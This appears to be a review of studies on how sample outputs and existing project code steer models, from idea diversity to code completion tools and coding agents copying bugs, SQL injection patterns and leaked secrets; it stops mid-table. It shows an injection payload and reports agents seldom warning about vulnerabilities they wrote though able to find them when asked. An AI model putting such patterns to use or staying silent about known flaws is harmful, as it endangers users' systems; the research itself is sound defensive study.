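Terwiesch and colleagues suggest that the examples may have anchored GPT-4 to familiar patterns, because the ideas it produced with examples received the lowest novelty ratings. But chance could easily explain the small difference in novelty between GPT-4's ideas with and without examples. The examples may also have improved the ideas, although the difference in how likely people were to buy the products narrowly missed statistical significance. In *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues describe a similar trade-off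 among people: designers who can see the leading entries in a contest produce better but less original work.

The researchers checked by hand that GPT-4 had not just reworked the six samples. They did not try a different set, so the results can't show whether the new ideas moved towards the subjects of the samples. A single sample might also narrow the output more than six that cover several subjects.

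The choice of model affected variety much more than the samples did. The researchers' diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more variety. Without samples, the score was 0.585 for GPT-4, 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.495 for o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers. The six samples lowered GPT-4's score by only about 0.01.

### When each output starts from a sample

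Developers often create training data by giving a model existing items, called seeds, and asking for variations. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, a 2024 survey, reports that the variety of the resulting data depends strongly on the number of seeds and on how the model transforms them.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, directly tested the effect of the number of seeds. They used between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write new problems with a similar structure. To keep the total number of problems the same, they requested 999 variations of each seed at the 0.1% level and nine at the 10% level.

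Their diversity score measures how evenly the new problems cover a reference set. The calculation first matches each new problem to the nearest reference problem, at an average distance A. It then finds the closest matching that gives every reference problem an equal share of the new ones, at an average distance B. If the new problems are bunched together, B is much larger than A. With K as the average distance between two randomly drawn reference problems, the score is

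diversity = e^(−(B − A) / K)

Suppose there are two reference problems, at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and two new problems, both at 0. Then A is 0 and B is 5, because one of the new problems has to be matched with the reference problem at 10. K is also 5, since two random draws are 10 apart half the time. The score is e^(−1), or about 0.37. If the new problems were at 0 and 10, the score would be 1.

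Sets made from more seeds had higher diversity scores, and small models trained on them generally solved more test problems. Across the seven sets, the correlation between diversity and accuracy was 0.97. A model trained on a set with one variation of every GSM8K problem did better than one trained on the original problems, so the rewriting itself did not cause the lower accuracy in the sets with few seeds.

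This is clear evidence that using only a few samples can limit variety, but Wang and colleagues had asked for close variations. They also had no set that GPT-4.1 wrote without samples, so the result shows how the number of samples affects variety, but not whether using samples is better or worse than using none.

In *LinkQA* (2025), a model wrote ten new questions from one, two or three seed questions. With more seeds, the new questions were less similar to each other. Each new question tended to follow one seed closely when the researchers combined seeds at random, but drew on the seeds more evenly when their content was related. Overall variety was about the same either way. If Tom pastes in several unrelated updates, the model might similarly follow one of them instead of picking up what they have in common.

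Varied samples can also produce more variety than no samples. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 student ideas and asked for new products that solved the same problems in different ways. The diversity score was 0.739, compared with 0.679 when GPT-4o worked without the students' ideas and 0.773 for the students' ideas themselves. Each new product started from a different sample, and the instructions specified what to keep and what to change.

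### A model's own earlier ideas

When a model writes a list, its first answers can act as samples for the later ones. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) call this fixation in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*. They compared 99 people with 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o. Each person or session produced ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas still visible.

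To avoid mistaking similar wording for similar ideas, the researchers sorted each idea by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product, using 28 categories in total. The first idea in a session covers three categories, one of each kind, and each later idea can add up to three more.

People and GPT-4o added new categories at almost the same rate, 1.020 and 1.023 per idea, but their first ideas differed much more. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories. The first ideas of ten people covered an average of 14.3, compared with 8.7 for ten sessions of GPT-4o and only 4.2 for ten of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model.

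Deng and colleagues argue that early ideas anchor later ones, but their rates alone do not show this, because GPT-4o could always see its earlier ideas. Comparing their two measures suggests that seeing them increased its variety overall. At 1.023 new categories per idea, ten ideas from one session cover about 12 categories (3 + 9 × 1.023), compared with 8.7 for ten first ideas from separate sessions. For people, the pattern was reversed, with one person's ten ideas covering about 12 categories and ten people's first ideas covering 14.3.

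Two other studies also found less variety when a model was asked for one item at a time. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked GPT-4o for one idea in each of 100 fresh sessions, its diversity score fell from 0.679 to 0.452. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) found that asking for 20 items per prompt instead of one lowered the similarity between items by 22% to 28%.

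A model that can see its earlier answers may avoid repeating them exactly but keep to their general theme, such as devices that track progress. In a fresh session, it may start with the same idea each time. A study of samples therefore has to request the same number of outputs per session with and without the sample. Otherwise, researchers may credit the sample with a difference caused by the number of outputs per session.

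Deng and colleagues also tested two ways to increase variety. One was to give each session a different persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. With randomly chosen personas, ten first ideas covered 14.1 categories, about as many as people's first ideas did. But each session then added only 0.88 new categories per idea, perhaps because the persona stayed in the prompt and led the model to repeat the same themes.

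The other method was a reasoning prompt, which told the model to write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expand them into full ideas. It raised the rate to 1.35 without personas and 1.07 with them. With both methods, GPT-4o produced 240 different combinations of categories in 830 ideas, compared with 196 for people and 85 for GPT-4o with neither method. Adding the reasoning prompt to personas helped less when the model gave its ideas one at a time, so part of the prompt's benefit probably came from planning all ten together.

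Revising each idea separately can also reduce variety. Terwiesch and colleagues had a model revise each of 100 product ideas twice to make it bolder. The revised ideas had a diversity score of only 0.575, and the model had added a scent to many of the products.

A sample may work somewhat like a persona, since it also stays in the prompt throughout a session. Using a different sample in each session could therefore produce more varied outputs than using the same one every time. This is an inference, since Deng and colleagues did not test sample outputs.

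### How much of the narrowing comes from the samples

De Freitas and colleagues suggest thinking of a model's training data as a set of examples that all its sessions share. On this view, a user's sample is a small addition to a very large set that has already narrowed the output. The GPT-4 results fit this description, since the six good ideas accounted for only about 7% to 17% of the gap in similarity between the model and the students.

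That share would differ for other models, even if the samples had the same effect. Without samples, GPT-4 Turbo's diversity score was 0.017 below the students'. If six samples lowered that score by 0.014, as they did for GPT-4, the samples would account for 45% of the resulting gap. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose first ideas were already nearly identical across sessions, the same six samples might make little difference or even increase variety.

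How much of the narrowing comes from the samples also depends on the instructions. When the instructions are to write close variations, as they were for the maths problems, the samples probably cause most of it. When the instructions are to come up with new ideas, and the samples only show what a good idea looks like, most of the narrowing seems to come from the model. The evidence for the second case is limited, because it comes from a single set of samples and a model released in 2023.

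## Bugs and insecure patterns copied by code completion tools

Code completion tools suggest code as a programmer types. Early tools completed a word or line, and current ones can write a whole function or propose changes elsewhere in a project. Most use a language model, and much of the model's prompt is code already in the project. That code acts as a sample output, although the programmer did not choose it as an example and may not know which parts the tool used.

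Much of this imitation is helpful, since new code should use the project's naming style and libraries. But the same files can contain bugs, abandoned experiments and shortcuts that someone meant to fix later.

### How nearby code changes new code

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested how buggy examples in a prompt affect Codex, a family of OpenAI models with extra training on public Python code. They asked Codex to solve problems from the HumanEval test set with three versions of the prompt. One included correct solutions to three other problems, one included subtly buggy solutions to three other problems, and one included no solved problems.

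The bugs were easy to miss. For example, one function should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but the buggy solution uses `s`, the variable for the whole sentence, where it should use `i`, the variable for a single word.

Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy sample solutions than when the samples were correct, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no sample solutions than with correct ones, so part of the gap may come from losing the help that correct samples give.

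*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the growing gap as unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts text better may also match the quality of its prompt more closely. Three buggy solutions in the prompt are evidence that their author makes mistakes. Larger models still solved more problems, even when the prompt contained buggy solutions.

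Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that buggy prompts confused Codex simply by being unusual, because public code contains many bugs of the same kind. But they measured only whether each new program was correct, so their results do not show whether Codex repeated the particular mistakes in the prompts.

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tracked one particular weakness. They had GitHub Copilot, a completion tool that then ran on a Codex model, write a Python function to remove an email address from a database of subscriptions. The risk in such a function is SQL injection, in which someone enters database commands where the program expects ordinary text. A vulnerable function might build its command like this:

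`"DELETE FROM subscriptions WHERE email = '" + email + "'"`

If a visitor enters `x' OR '1'='1` as the address, the condition is true for every row, and the command deletes everyone's subscriptions. A secure function passes the address to the database separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command.

In two versions of the prompt, the researchers added another database function above the one Copilot had to write. The added function was secure in one version and vulnerable in the other.

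| Function added above the gap | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Secure function | 0 of 18 (0%) |
| Vulnerable function | 17 of 18 (94%) |

None of the 14 other changes tested had nearly as large an effect. They included misspelling words, switching to another database library and rewording the comment that described the task. Across the 14 changes, the share of vulnerable suggestions ranged from 16% to 57%. When a comment said that someone had fixed an SQL injection vulnerability, 12 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable, twice as many as without that comment.

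Copilot's task was the same in all three rows of the table, so memorized training data alone cannot explain the difference between 0% and 94%. Copilot could have copied the way the added function builds a command without copying its wording, and concept induction is one mechanism that might allow this. The experiment's main weakness is that it used only one task.

Copilot's default suggestions later became more secure. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated scenarios from the wider study with later versions of the tool. Several scenarios no longer produced any vulnerable code, although 10 of 22 suggestions in another still had the weakness being tested for. This improvement does not show that a nearby vulnerable function has less influence on what Copilot suggests.

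### Bugs that a model ignores or recalls

A code completion tool can make a wrong suggestion after buggy code without copying the bug. The function below should return `True` if a bank balance ever falls below zero. Suppose a programmer has written the first four lines and the tool adds the last three.

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
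        if balance < 0:
            return True
    return False
```

The fourth line should have `+=` instead of `-=`. After a deposit of 1, the program records a balance of −1 and wrongly returns `True`. The last three lines would be correct if the fourth line used `+=`. They fail to allow for the programmer's mistake but do not repeat it. The tool could have written `if balance > 0`, which would make the function work despite the reversed sign.

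*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines a potential bug as a small edit to the start of a program, after which an ending that used to complete the program correctly no longer does. In buggy-code completion, the model is given the specification and the edited start and must produce a program that meets the specification. The model may change the edited start as well as add to it.

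The researchers made 1,896 test cases by reversing an operator in a correct solution, as in the bank example. They made a second set from coding-contest entries, pairing a rejected program with the same person's later, accepted version. The table gives the average chance that a single completion passes all the tests.

| Model and test set | Correct start | Start with a potential bug | Start removed |
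|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B, reversed operators | 54.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| CodeGen-2B, contest entries | 37.8% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| InCoder-6B, reversed operators | 50.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| InCoder-6B, contest entries | 32.3% | 1.8% | 6.4% |

CodeGen-2B's pass rate is 51.8 percentage points lower when the code it is given to complete contains a reversed operator than when that code is correct. Giving the model no starting code lowers the pass rate by 45.6 points, because correct starting code contains much of the solution. The buggy start is therefore only 6.2 points worse than no start.

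Dinh and colleagues then inspected CodeGen-2B's failures and found that in 90% of instances the model had failed to react to the bug, and its usual completions stayed the same. The model wrote ordinary code as if the unusual line were not there, which is closer to the opposite of copying. In other cases, its completions changed considerably but still failed. The study is good evidence that a bug in unfinished code harms completions, but weak evidence that models copy such bugs.

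A model can also reproduce an old bug that is not in its prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs in real Java projects. They gave each model the code before the buggy line, asked it to continue, and compared the first line it wrote with the historical bug and with the programmers' later correction.

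The researchers could not run individual lines as programs, so they counted a line as buggy if it matched the historical bug or was more similar to it than to the correction. By this measure, GPT-4o wrote 184 buggy lines, of which 152 (83%) were identical to the historical bug.

The paper gives an average of 44.44% across the models, but the shares it lists for the seven models range from 15% to 82.61% and average about 37%. The researchers withheld the buggy line, so neither average measures copying from the prompt. They interpret exact matches as memorisation, since the models may have seen the same projects in training.

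A test on newer bugs supports that interpretation. The ConDefects collection contains bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. Only 117 of GPT-4o's 567 buggy lines (21%) on this collection were exact matches. The two collections may differ in ways other than age, so the drop does not show how many of the Defects4J matches came from memory.

A model's output can also match a historical bug exactly because people and models tend to make the same slip. In one example, a program should create `iterator2` from `p2`, but the historical bug used `p1`, and GPT-3.5 wrote `p1` too. If the line above creates `iterator1` from `p1`, the model could have copied `p1` from that correct line in the prompt rather than from the bug.

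Removing a bug from a project should stop a code completion tool from copying it, but the tool may still write the bug if the model learned it in training. To tell copied bugs from learned ones, researchers need to run the same task with and without the bug in the prompt.

### Defects in commented-out code

*Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with commented-out code, which is code a programmer has disabled by turning it into a comment. In Python, this means putting a "#" at the start of each line. The computer skips those lines, but a completion tool may still include them in its prompt.

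The researchers collected 1,000 Python files, each with a defect detectable by CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of fault. They cut the defective code out of each file and had GitHub Copilot and Cursor fill the gap, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then repeated the test with the removed code put back as a comment, at each of 11 positions from eight lines above the gap to three lines below it. CodeQL checked whether the new code had the original defect.

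| Outputs with the defect, per 1,000 | No commented-out code | Defective comment, average position | Defective comment, worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with GPT-4o | 394 | 483 | 615 |
| Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 502 | 658 |
| Cursor with GPT-4o | 426 | 533 | 585 |
| Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 717 | 763 |

The paper's most prominent figure, 58.17%, is the relative increase from 416 to 658 in the second row, not the share of outputs with the defect, which was 65.8%. That share rose by 24 percentage points at that position, and by an average of 9 to 13 points across positions, depending on the tool and model.

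The tools recreated 39% to 59% of the defects without seeing them. The files came from public repositories, so the models may have recalled some of the code, and other defects may be common coding mistakes. Both explanations could apply with or without the comment, but the prompts differed only in the comment, so it must have caused the increase.

In Copilot, a defective comment below the gap Copilot was filling raised the number of defects by 44–58%, compared with 5–13% for one above it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference is due to "fill in the middle", a method that gives the model the code after the gap as well as the code before it. Cursor did not show the same pattern.

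In real projects, the researchers also found 63% of commented-out code one to eight lines above similar working code, and only 7% one to three lines below it. The 58.17% increase therefore comes from an unusual position.

Of the 1,000 cases, 207 were security vulnerabilities and 340 were faults that only make code harder to maintain. The tools reproduced vulnerabilities less often than some other kinds of defect.

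As a control, the researchers inserted random, defect-free commented-out code of the same length. It led to fewer defects than the defective comments did, so the presence of a comment alone does not explain the increase. A corrected version of the missing code would have been a better control, but they did not test one. The defective comment also shows the tool what the missing code was for. If that code opened an encrypted connection, for example, the tool might write something else without the comment and have no opportunity to make the same mistake. Some of the increase may therefore come from the tool attempting the original task more often.

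### Half-deleted defects and instructions to ignore them

Huang and colleagues also deleted the second half of each defective comment. The remaining half still increased the number of defects for both tools and both models.

| Average increase in defects | Whole comment | First half only | Whole comment, marked "Vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with GPT-4o | 23% | 10% | 15% |
| Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 20% |
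| Cursor with GPT-4o | 25% | 32% | 32% |
| Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 18% | 17% |

The researchers conclude that the tools reason about the comment and complete the defect, rather than merely copying the comment. Their own example has a simpler explanation. The defect is a call to `ssl.wrap_socket` that does not specify a security protocol version. The function's name comes near the start of the comment, so it remains after the deletion. A tool could copy the name, finish the call in the usual way and leave out the version. To test for reasoning, the researchers would have to look separately at cases where the deleted half contained the fault itself.

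Marking the comment as vulnerable at both ends reduced the effect in three of the four combinations, but never came close to removing it.

In another test, the researchers placed the comment one line below the gap and added the instruction "Do not refer to the commented-out code." This lowered the number of defects by between 4.93% and 21.84%. Those percentages are shares of all defects, including ones the tools would have produced without any comment, which the instruction was not meant to prevent. The last column below gives the reduction as a share of only the defects that the comment added.

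| Outputs with the defect, per 1,000 | No comment | Comment below the gap | Comment plus instruction | Share of added defects removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 | 55% |
| Copilot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 | 29% |
| Cursor with GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 | More than all |
| Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 | 23% |

By this measure, the instruction worked much better with GPT-4o than one would expect from the maximum of 21.84%. In Cursor, it reduced defects to below the level found without a comment. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, most of the added defects remained. The instruction might also have affected defects unrelated to the comment, and the researchers did not test it on files without a comment.

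Huang and colleagues examined 6,403 popular Python repositories and found commented-out code in 84.62% of them, but in only 13.09% of individual files. Among the files with commented-out code that the researchers could scan after restoring it, 18.58% had a defect in that code. If those files are typical, about 2.4% of all Python files contain defective commented-out code (13.09% × 18.58%).

### Recent edits, undone edits and test files

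Newer completion tools use samples from further away. With "next edit suggestions", which appeared in 2025, the tool follows a programmer's changes and proposes the next one, sometimes elsewhere in the file or in a different file. The programmer presses Tab to accept it.

Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, examined the published code of GitHub Copilot and the Zed editor to see what goes into the prompt. The tools include the code around the cursor, recently viewed files, recent edits and related code from elsewhere in the project. The edit history can contain text that the programmer has since removed with undo.

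The researchers built Java test cases to see whether insecure code or secrets would pass from each source into a suggestion:

- For recently viewed files, they opened a settings file containing a secret, such as an access key, and then worked in a file without one.
- For recent edits, they left unsafe database commands in the edit history and then worked in code that used safe commands.
- For undone edits, they typed a password or key into the code and immediately undid the change.
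- For test files, they put code that opened files without checking their location into the project's tests, and then edited the main program.

They tried ten cases of each kind in four editors. They also tested Zeta, the model used in Zed, on reconstructed prompts, running each case ten times. The last row shows a test with no insecure example, in which the tools had to choose an encryption or hashing method.

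| Insecure suggestions | Cursor | Copilot | Trae | Zed | Zeta alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently viewed file | 90% | 70% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Recent edits | 80% | 70% | 70% | 0% | 33% |
| Undone edit | 70% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Test file | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No insecure example | 40% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |

With only ten cases, a result of 70% is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%, so the table does not show which of Cursor, Copilot and Trae is safest. Zed's 0% for recent edits stands out. Zeta copied the unsafe pattern in 33% of runs when the researchers wrote the prompt themselves, so the way Zed assembles its prompt may have affected the result.

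The figures for secrets are the strongest evidence of copying. If an access key appears only in a settings file, a model that outputs it cannot have learned it in training and must have copied it. The same is true of a password that the programmer typed and then undid.

The 100% for test files is less informative because Lyu and colleagues did not repeat the cases with secure test files. Leaving out a check on a file's location is a common mistake, and a tool that usually leaves it out would fail every case whatever the tests contained. The last row shows that the tools often wrote insecure code without an example, but it is not a baseline for the other rows because it involves a different weakness.

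Similar leaks happen outside the laboratory. Lyu and colleagues cite a report from a developer who briefly opened a settings file containing a secret key. The editor later suggested the key in plain text in other code, even after the developer had added the file to the editor's ignore list, because recently viewed files reached the prompt by another route.

In the researchers' survey, 62.4% of 269 respondents said they had seen a tool suggest test data, such as keys, for use in a live program. This figure does not measure how many suggestions have the problem, and many of the respondents worked for the same company. The rates in the table do not measure how common the problem is either, since the researchers designed every case to trigger it.

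### How well each design isolates copying

| Study | What changed in the prompt | Could recall explain the main result? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Correct, buggy or no solutions to other problems | No | Measured correctness, not whether the same bug returned |
| Pearce and colleagues | A secure, vulnerable or no extra function | No | One task and 18 suggestions for each added function |
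| Dinh and colleagues | A correct, faulty or missing start | No | Most failures came from ignoring the bug |
| Guo and colleagues | Nothing, since the bug was never in the prompt | Yes | Cannot measure copying of the bug from the prompt |
| Huang and colleagues | Defective, random or no commented-out code | No, for the increase | No corrected version of the same code |
| Lyu and colleagues | Nothing, since the insecure source was always there | Not for unique secrets, but possibly for common weaknesses | No clean version, and ten cases for each result |

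Pearce and colleagues used the cleanest design, because they changed the security of a nearby function and then looked for the same weakness in the new code. Huang and colleagues tested far more cases and newer models. Adding a corrected version of each comment to Huang and colleagues' experiment would combine the strengths of both studies.

It is less clear how readily newer models copy a vulnerability from a single example. *SoK* (2025) describes a test in which models, including Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout, were given one short function in either its vulnerable or patched form. Most vulnerabilities rarely reappeared in the models' output, and the paper concludes that modern models are resistant to such copying.

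This does not necessarily contradict *Comment Traps*. The comments in that study contained the exact code missing from the gap, which is a much closer match than an example from elsewhere would usually be. Z-ICL found a similar difference with labels, where a wrong label did far more harm on a nearly identical example than on a loosely related one. The percentages in *Comment Traps* also may not apply to current tools, because the tools it tested ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced.

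All these experiments placed the sample near the gap or in a part of the project that the tool already used. A coding agent searches the project for files to read, so it may find an insecure example that a completion tool would never include.

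## Vulnerabilities copied by coding agents from existing code

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether recent coding agents copy vulnerabilities from a project's existing files. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 in the agent program Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

### One task in two versions of a project

For each task, the researchers compared two versions of the project that differed only in whether related code was secure, and measured how often the model's program was both correct and secure. The context-security gap is that rate when the related code was secure minus the rate when it was insecure. On C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's programs were correct and secure 91.0% of the time with secure related code and 42.0% with insecure related code, a gap of 49 percentage points.

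One task came from OpenSC, a project for using smart cards. The agent had to complete a function that adds two bytes to the end of a file path. The path has limited space, so a safe function first checks that two more bytes will fit. Another file, for a different make of card, contained almost the same function, which had the check in the secure version of the project but not in the insecure one.

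The paper prints one GPT-5.6 Sol run for each version. In both, the agent found the other function and copied its code into the gap. In the version with the check, it also copied the check and its error message, "Wrong path length". The agent wrote the same lines without the check when it was missing from the other function, and a test input crashed the program. The model's reasoning is encrypted, but the visible steps suggest that the agent produced the secure program by copying, just as it did the insecure one.

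### Web applications with unrelated neighbours

In the first of two settings, agents wrote web backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server. The researchers combined 24 specifications with four programming frameworks to make 96 tasks. The project already contained up to five finished applications in neighbouring folders, which the new application didn't need. Each of these finished applications could have at least one of the same kinds of vulnerability, such as SQL injection or badly stored passwords.

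The tasks didn't require the neighbours, so the researchers could also run them without any. The table shows the change from that baseline in the share of correct and secure programs, in percentage points. Most of these figures come directly from the paper, and the other two are calculated from the averages and gaps it reports.

| | Insecure neighbours | Secure neighbours | Context-security gap |
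|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

Each agent attempted each task three times, producing 288 programs per condition, so a drop of 2.1 points is only six programs. If the runs were independent and about half of the programs passed, the difference averaged over the three agents would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. Chance could then explain the 3.4-point loss, but probably not the 7.8-point gap between secure and insecure neighbours.

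### Larger gaps in C and C++ projects

The second setting used five real projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. The researchers started with 1,507 known memory-safety vulnerabilities, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. In 804 cases, the fix changed a single function, and 253 of those had similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers checked about 50 by hand and kept 20.

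For each one, they removed the code around the flaw and described what the missing part should do, without mentioning the vulnerability. They then edited similar code elsewhere in the project to make a secure and an insecure version. Each agent attempted each task five times in each version. An attempt passed if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer triggered it.

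All five agents did worse beside insecure code. The gaps ranged from 25 to 49 points and averaged 35.4.

The C setting has no neutral baseline. In the web setting, the researchers could leave out the neighbouring applications, but a C project depends on the code around the missing part, and removing that code would change the task. The gap in pass rates between secure and insecure surrounding code therefore combines the help from secure code with the harm from insecure code. If GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed 80% of the time with neither influence, 38 points of its 49-point gap would be harm and 11 would be help. If it would have passed 50% of the time, 8 points would be harm and 41 would be help. In the web setting, most of this agent's gap came from help.

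Sun and colleagues suggest that the gap was larger in C and C++ because agents had to use the surrounding code to complete the function. The choice of tasks probably contributed too. The researchers kept only tasks with a close match elsewhere in the project, then made the matching code consistently secure or consistently insecure. A typical change to a real project may have both secure and insecure examples nearby, or no close match, so 35.4 points is not an estimate of the average effect in everyday work. Compiling is also a weak test of correctness, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

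The agents may have seen these public projects in training. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its reasoning records, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source in half of its runs but failed because it had no network access. Memory could affect how often an agent passed, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two versions of the project, because the agent had the same memory in both.

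### Instructions to follow the style or be careful

Sun and colleagues also added instructions to the prompt. One was to explore how the project organised its code and follow the same structure and style. Another was a warning: "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." A third, the security hint, was to follow best practices, with no mention of existing code.

| Added instruction, C and C++ tasks | Context-security gap across the five agents |
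|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing structure and style | 39 to 55 points |
| The warning or the security hint | 11 to 32 points |

With the security hint, GPT-5.6 Sol passed every time beside secure code. Beside insecure code, the hint raised its pass rate by 26 points, but only to 68%. The hint narrowed the gap between secure and insecure code more than the warning did for GLM 5.3 and both Claude models, while the warning narrowed it more for the two GPT models.

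Agents followed the project's insecure patterns more often when they were given an instruction about style, even though it didn't mention security. In the web setting, the instruction doubled GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. It also increased the benefit of secure neighbours for all three agents. With the instruction, five neighbours had a larger effect than one, whether they were secure or insecure.

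In the web setting, compared with no added instruction, the warning removed Claude Opus 5's loss from insecure neighbours, reduced GLM 5.3's and left GPT-5.6 Sol's unchanged. But the warning also gave agents the location of the other applications, which the original prompt did not. The style instruction gave it too, so comparing the warning with that instruction is fairer.

Compared with that instruction, the warning reduced both the harm from insecure neighbouring code and the help from secure neighbouring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code rather than distinguishing good examples from bad. A user who gives this warning in a well-maintained project may therefore lose some of the benefit of its good code.

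### Vulnerabilities that don't apply to the task

Existing insecure code could make an agent's new code worse in two ways. The agent might copy a particular unsafe pattern, or it might treat the insecure code as a sign of a careless project and write careless code throughout. The second explanation resembles one that researchers proposed for Codex, which wrote worse programs when shown buggy solutions to unrelated problems.

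To distinguish the two explanations, Sun and colleagues used neighbours whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new application. For example, an agent writing an application that never runs system commands can't copy a flaw in how another application runs them. If the general explanation is correct, the rest of the new application should still be less secure.

The agents mostly did not write more vulnerabilities when the existing code was insecure. The changes were small and differed in direction between agents, even when the agents were told to follow the existing style. The researchers then added one kind of vulnerability at a time to neighbouring programs that were otherwise secure. New programs had more vulnerabilities of the same kind, especially weak password protection, access to files outside the permitted folder, and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another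 user's browser. Other kinds did not consistently increase.

These results count against simple exposure to bad code as the cause. They fit an agent that looks for code doing a similar job and adapts it. Exposure could still have a small general effect, because even relevant neighbours had effects of only a few points in this setting.

### Asking agents about their own bugs

The researchers next asked three of the agents about vulnerable C and C++ programs the agents had written beside insecure code. After each program, they asked in one copy of the conversation whether the program contained any bugs, and in a separate copy why the agent had written the code that way. They counted a review only if it identified the vulnerability being tested, and an explanation only if it cited another place in the project with a similar flaw.

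| Share of vulnerable programs (%) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GLM 5.3 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent found the target vulnerability in review | 64.2 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 69.9 |
| Agent cited similarly vulnerable code in its explanation | 75.0 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 76.5 |

The agents rarely raised these problems unprompted, though they could often identify them when asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the vulnerability in its final message in 11.8% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. The other three agents never did.

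The review figure doesn't show how well agents distinguish secure code from insecure code. The researchers asked only about vulnerable programs, so an agent that reports bugs in almost everything would also do well. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models correct and incorrect programs to judge, and the models were right only 53% of the time. Some accepted most of the incorrect programs, while others rejected about half of the correct ones. The incorrect programs contained ordinary errors in what the program did, which may be harder to spot than a missing memory check.

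### Do the explanations reveal the cause?

An agent writes its explanation after the program, with the earlier conversation still in its context. An explanation such as "I followed the existing function" may accurately describe what happened, or it may just be a plausible reason for code that resembles the existing function. The researchers did not ask for explanations of secure programs or of programs written beside secure code. If agents cite nearby code just as often in those cases, the 76.5% figure is weak evidence of why vulnerabilities appear.

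The comparison between project versions is better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 58% of the time beside insecure code and 9% beside secure code. If it would also have failed that 9% of tasks beside insecure code, then 49 of every 58 failures there (84%) depended on the project version. The researchers did not ask this agent for explanations, so the 84% figure can't confirm the percentages in the table. But it shows that existing code had a large effect, whatever reasons the agents gave.

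*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had two conflicting formats for identification numbers in its context. The agent discussed the conflict in 22 of them, but always used the format from the files most closely related to its task. An agent's mention of a file therefore doesn't establish that the file influenced the result.

A more direct test would change only the code cited in an explanation. In the OpenSC case, researchers could add the length check to the function for the other card. If the vulnerability then stopped appearing in repeated runs, that would support the explanation, but if it still appeared, the agent probably had another source for the pattern.

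### Design choices copied from a project

Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents copy choices that don't affect whether a program works, such as looking up a label in a table rather than finding it through a chain of "if" statements. They ran 5,625 trials in total, using two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex.

When the project had no relevant examples, the four agents chose the usual option in 359 of 360 trials across six pairs of options. When all the existing code used the opposite option, they switched to that one, again in 359 of 360 trials. For instance, they used a lookup table in 59 of 60 trials without examples and in none of 60 when the project used "if" chains.

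The prompt in these trials told agents to follow the project's conventions, which partly explains the switch. Both options passed the same tests, so neither was a bug. The "if" chain is arguably the clumsier design, so the result shows that an agent will give up its usual choice to match a project, but not that it would accept a design that caused real problems.

The location of an example mattered more than the number of examples. The codebase had three files for tasks and three for projects, and the agents had to add a feature for tasks.

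| Files using the less usual option | Trials in which agents chose it |
|---|---|
| One task file | 21% |
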